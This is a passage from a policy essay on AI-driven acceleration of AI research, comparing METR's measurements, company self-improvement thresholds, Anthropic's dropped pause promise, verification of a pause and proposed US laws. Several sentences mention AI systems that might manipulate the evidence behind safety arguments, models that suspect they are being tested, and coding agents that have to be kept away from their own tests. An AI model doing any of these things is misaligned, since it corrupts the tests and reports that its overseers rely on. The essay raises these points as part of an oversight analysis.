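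### Sceptical readings

AECI measures well-specified tasks, and scores on many of its benchmarks are approaching the maximum. Research also involves tasks that are hard to score, and models are weaker at those. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. But when METR had models design new AI evaluations in the same round of tests, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

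Anthropic answers that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks, fixing it and trying again, rather than from brilliant choices of problem. Models are good at most of those steps, so one person could direct far more work than before even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well. This argument seems right about speed and fits METR's finding that progress accelerated while AI still lacked independence. It is less reassuring about the gate, because deciding whether a new model is safe is among the tasks that depend most on judgment.

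Another sceptical reading is that Anthropic's models have improved mainly on the tests Anthropic uses. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the earlier jump in scores with Mythos Preview, suggests that the company may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks. It also suggests that an unusually large amount of training compute may have caused part of the jump, in which case progress might later slow again. METR's finding on compute counts against that explanation for the acceleration it measured. The benchmark question is harder to settle, because one of METR's own explanations for the 1.4 figure assumes that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

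The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, since every estimate METR reported is above 1. The evidence for a doubling is weaker, and there is hardly any for a year-long extrapolation.

### The companies' thresholds

Several AI companies have written policies that name a level of self-improvement at which they would take extra precautions. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, either of two conditions meets the threshold:

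- *Full automation.* Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- *Dramatic acceleration.* Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as they would without AI's help. It must also be plausible that automated research is substantially responsible, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

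For the second condition, Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. "Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one year. Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April revision that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, after readers found the earlier wording ambiguous.

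OpenAI and Google DeepMind have drawn the line in other places. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025:

| Policy | Acceleration | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the earlier rate of progress | AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers |
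| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | An AI research scientist better than any person |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | AI could replace any Google team working on improving AI, at about the same cost |

Both OpenAI conditions belong to the framework's highest level, Critical. At that level, the company had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A lower level, High, applied when a model helped every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would.

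A company progressing at 1.9 times its old rate would be just below Anthropic's acceleration threshold, far below OpenAI's and probably above Google DeepMind's. It would be fairly clear when a company had reached OpenAI's threshold of five times the old rate, but a lot could happen before then. Google DeepMind's threshold, "substantially faster", could trigger precautions early, but the company decides what counts as substantial.

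### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Cotra thinks Anthropic's models have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic wrote in documents for its November stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

Anthropic was less sure in private than in public that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that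 "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its acceleration assessment, agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it calls an early warning.

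Statistical gates have the same difficulty with small gains, but this gate has to detect a danger. The measured value is 1.9, the threshold is 2, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic waits until it is confident that the pace has doubled, it may act long after the fact. For an early warning, it seems better to act once doubling is plausible, because unnecessary precautions do much less harm than late ones. That condition has probably been met already. Anthropic's policy uses a similar standard for the cause of the acceleration, which only has to be plausible. For the doubling itself, the test is what Anthropic "observes or expects", so the decision rests with the company.

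### What crossing the line requires

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training. The policy separates the company's own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans at this level are:

- to carry out ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with the published principles for Claude;
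- to assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
- to become better than outside bug hunters at finding ways round its safeguards;
- to publish risk reports on the results, with review by at least one outside expert.

These precautions are useful, but Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April 2026, so crossing the threshold would not change everything at once.

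Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations come closer to a gate. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that users, thieves backed by a powerful state, and its own employees, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves for some other reason. Anthropic warns that by this stage AI systems may have done much of the research behind the safety argument, so reviewers should consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

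Anthropic aims to follow these recommendations but will not commit to doing so unconditionally. Its commitments are firmer when it can be confident that its main competitors are doing the same.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when it presented the results. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of research accelerating greatly before it was fully automated. Later that year, METR measured roughly that kind of acceleration at Anthropic.

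METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's risk report because of information from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report depended substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that the public could not see.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August report's separate argument about misaligned models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was again that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training.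 They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A safety argument based on a model's limited ability is weak support for a self-improving loop, because the loop is meant to remove those limits. The argument can justify accepting today's model, but it becomes harder to make with each new generation. A company that relies on it needs a different argument ready before it fails, and that replacement is harder to build when models suspect they are being tested.

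In October, Anthropic announced that six outside reviewers from METR would get access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can still require narrow redactions.

### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, had a stronger gate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A rewrite in February 2026 removed that promise.

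Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

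Critics think Anthropic is loosening its own gate as the stakes rise. In November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported, and the organizers cited the February decision. The statement also accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

Anthropic describes a real problem, but it concedes in its policy that the situation it fears had "not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise before anyone had tested whether a pause by a leading developer might persuade others to follow or push governments to act. Freedom to pause is much weaker than an obligation because it does nothing to offset the competitive pressure to continue.

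The old promise may have been weaker than it seemed, though, because Anthropic could rewrite it at any time. OpenAI's 2025 framework was also conditional, since it let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Developers can edit voluntary gates like these. People had to keep a coding agent away from its own tests for the same reason, and the obvious remedy is to give someone else control of the gate.

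### A pause that others could verify

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause its own development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

This is a proposal, and no such agreement exists. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who resolves disputes.

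Verification is the main difficulty. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many other uses, and that a developer who cheated could take the lead. Countries took decades to build inspection systems for other technologies, such as the one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. If recursive self-improvement produces algorithms that need less computing power for training, a secret run will need fewer chips each year and become harder to find.

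A pause would also need a trigger that everyone could measure. METR had eleven weeks of access and a willing company, and its estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Rival companies in rival countries would have much less evidence. A limit on the computing power used for a training run would be easier to check, but it would miss progress from better algorithms.

### Proposed laws

Governments could impose a gate without the companies' agreement. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, but neither ban is law.

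Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the September bill would criminalize AI that already exists. A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would have a similar problem, because people disagree about what the term means. If a law banned any AI that helps build better AI, it would cover Claude writing Anthropic's code and AlphaEvolve speeding up the training of Gemini. If it banned only loops with no human involvement, a company could comply by having an employee approve changes that nobody had time to read. A workable definition would probably have to specify which decisions people must make and how much information and time they need to make them.

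The SAFE AI Act takes a more gradual approach. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described it in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The draft would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. As of December 4, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

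Evaluators inside the companies could fix some of the problems with METR's assessment. They could see the evidence that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish, and a company could not easily end a legally required inspection. But they would need enough expertise to judge the evidence, and the public would still have to trust their conclusions.

A speed limit would work like the delays tied to progress that Ord mentions, but it would be hard to enforce. If the government allowed progress at up to 1.5 times the rate of 2024 and 2025, Anthropic would be breaking the limit by METR's main estimate but not by the estimate that includes all developers. Companies would argue for whichever measure suited them, and might hold back their models' scores on the official tests. A national limit would also leave foreign developers free to continue, and Anthropic raises the same objection to pausing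 alone.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured for public models, it would double five times in that period. The first evaluators would then be testing models that could complete tasks 32 times as long as when Congress passed the law.
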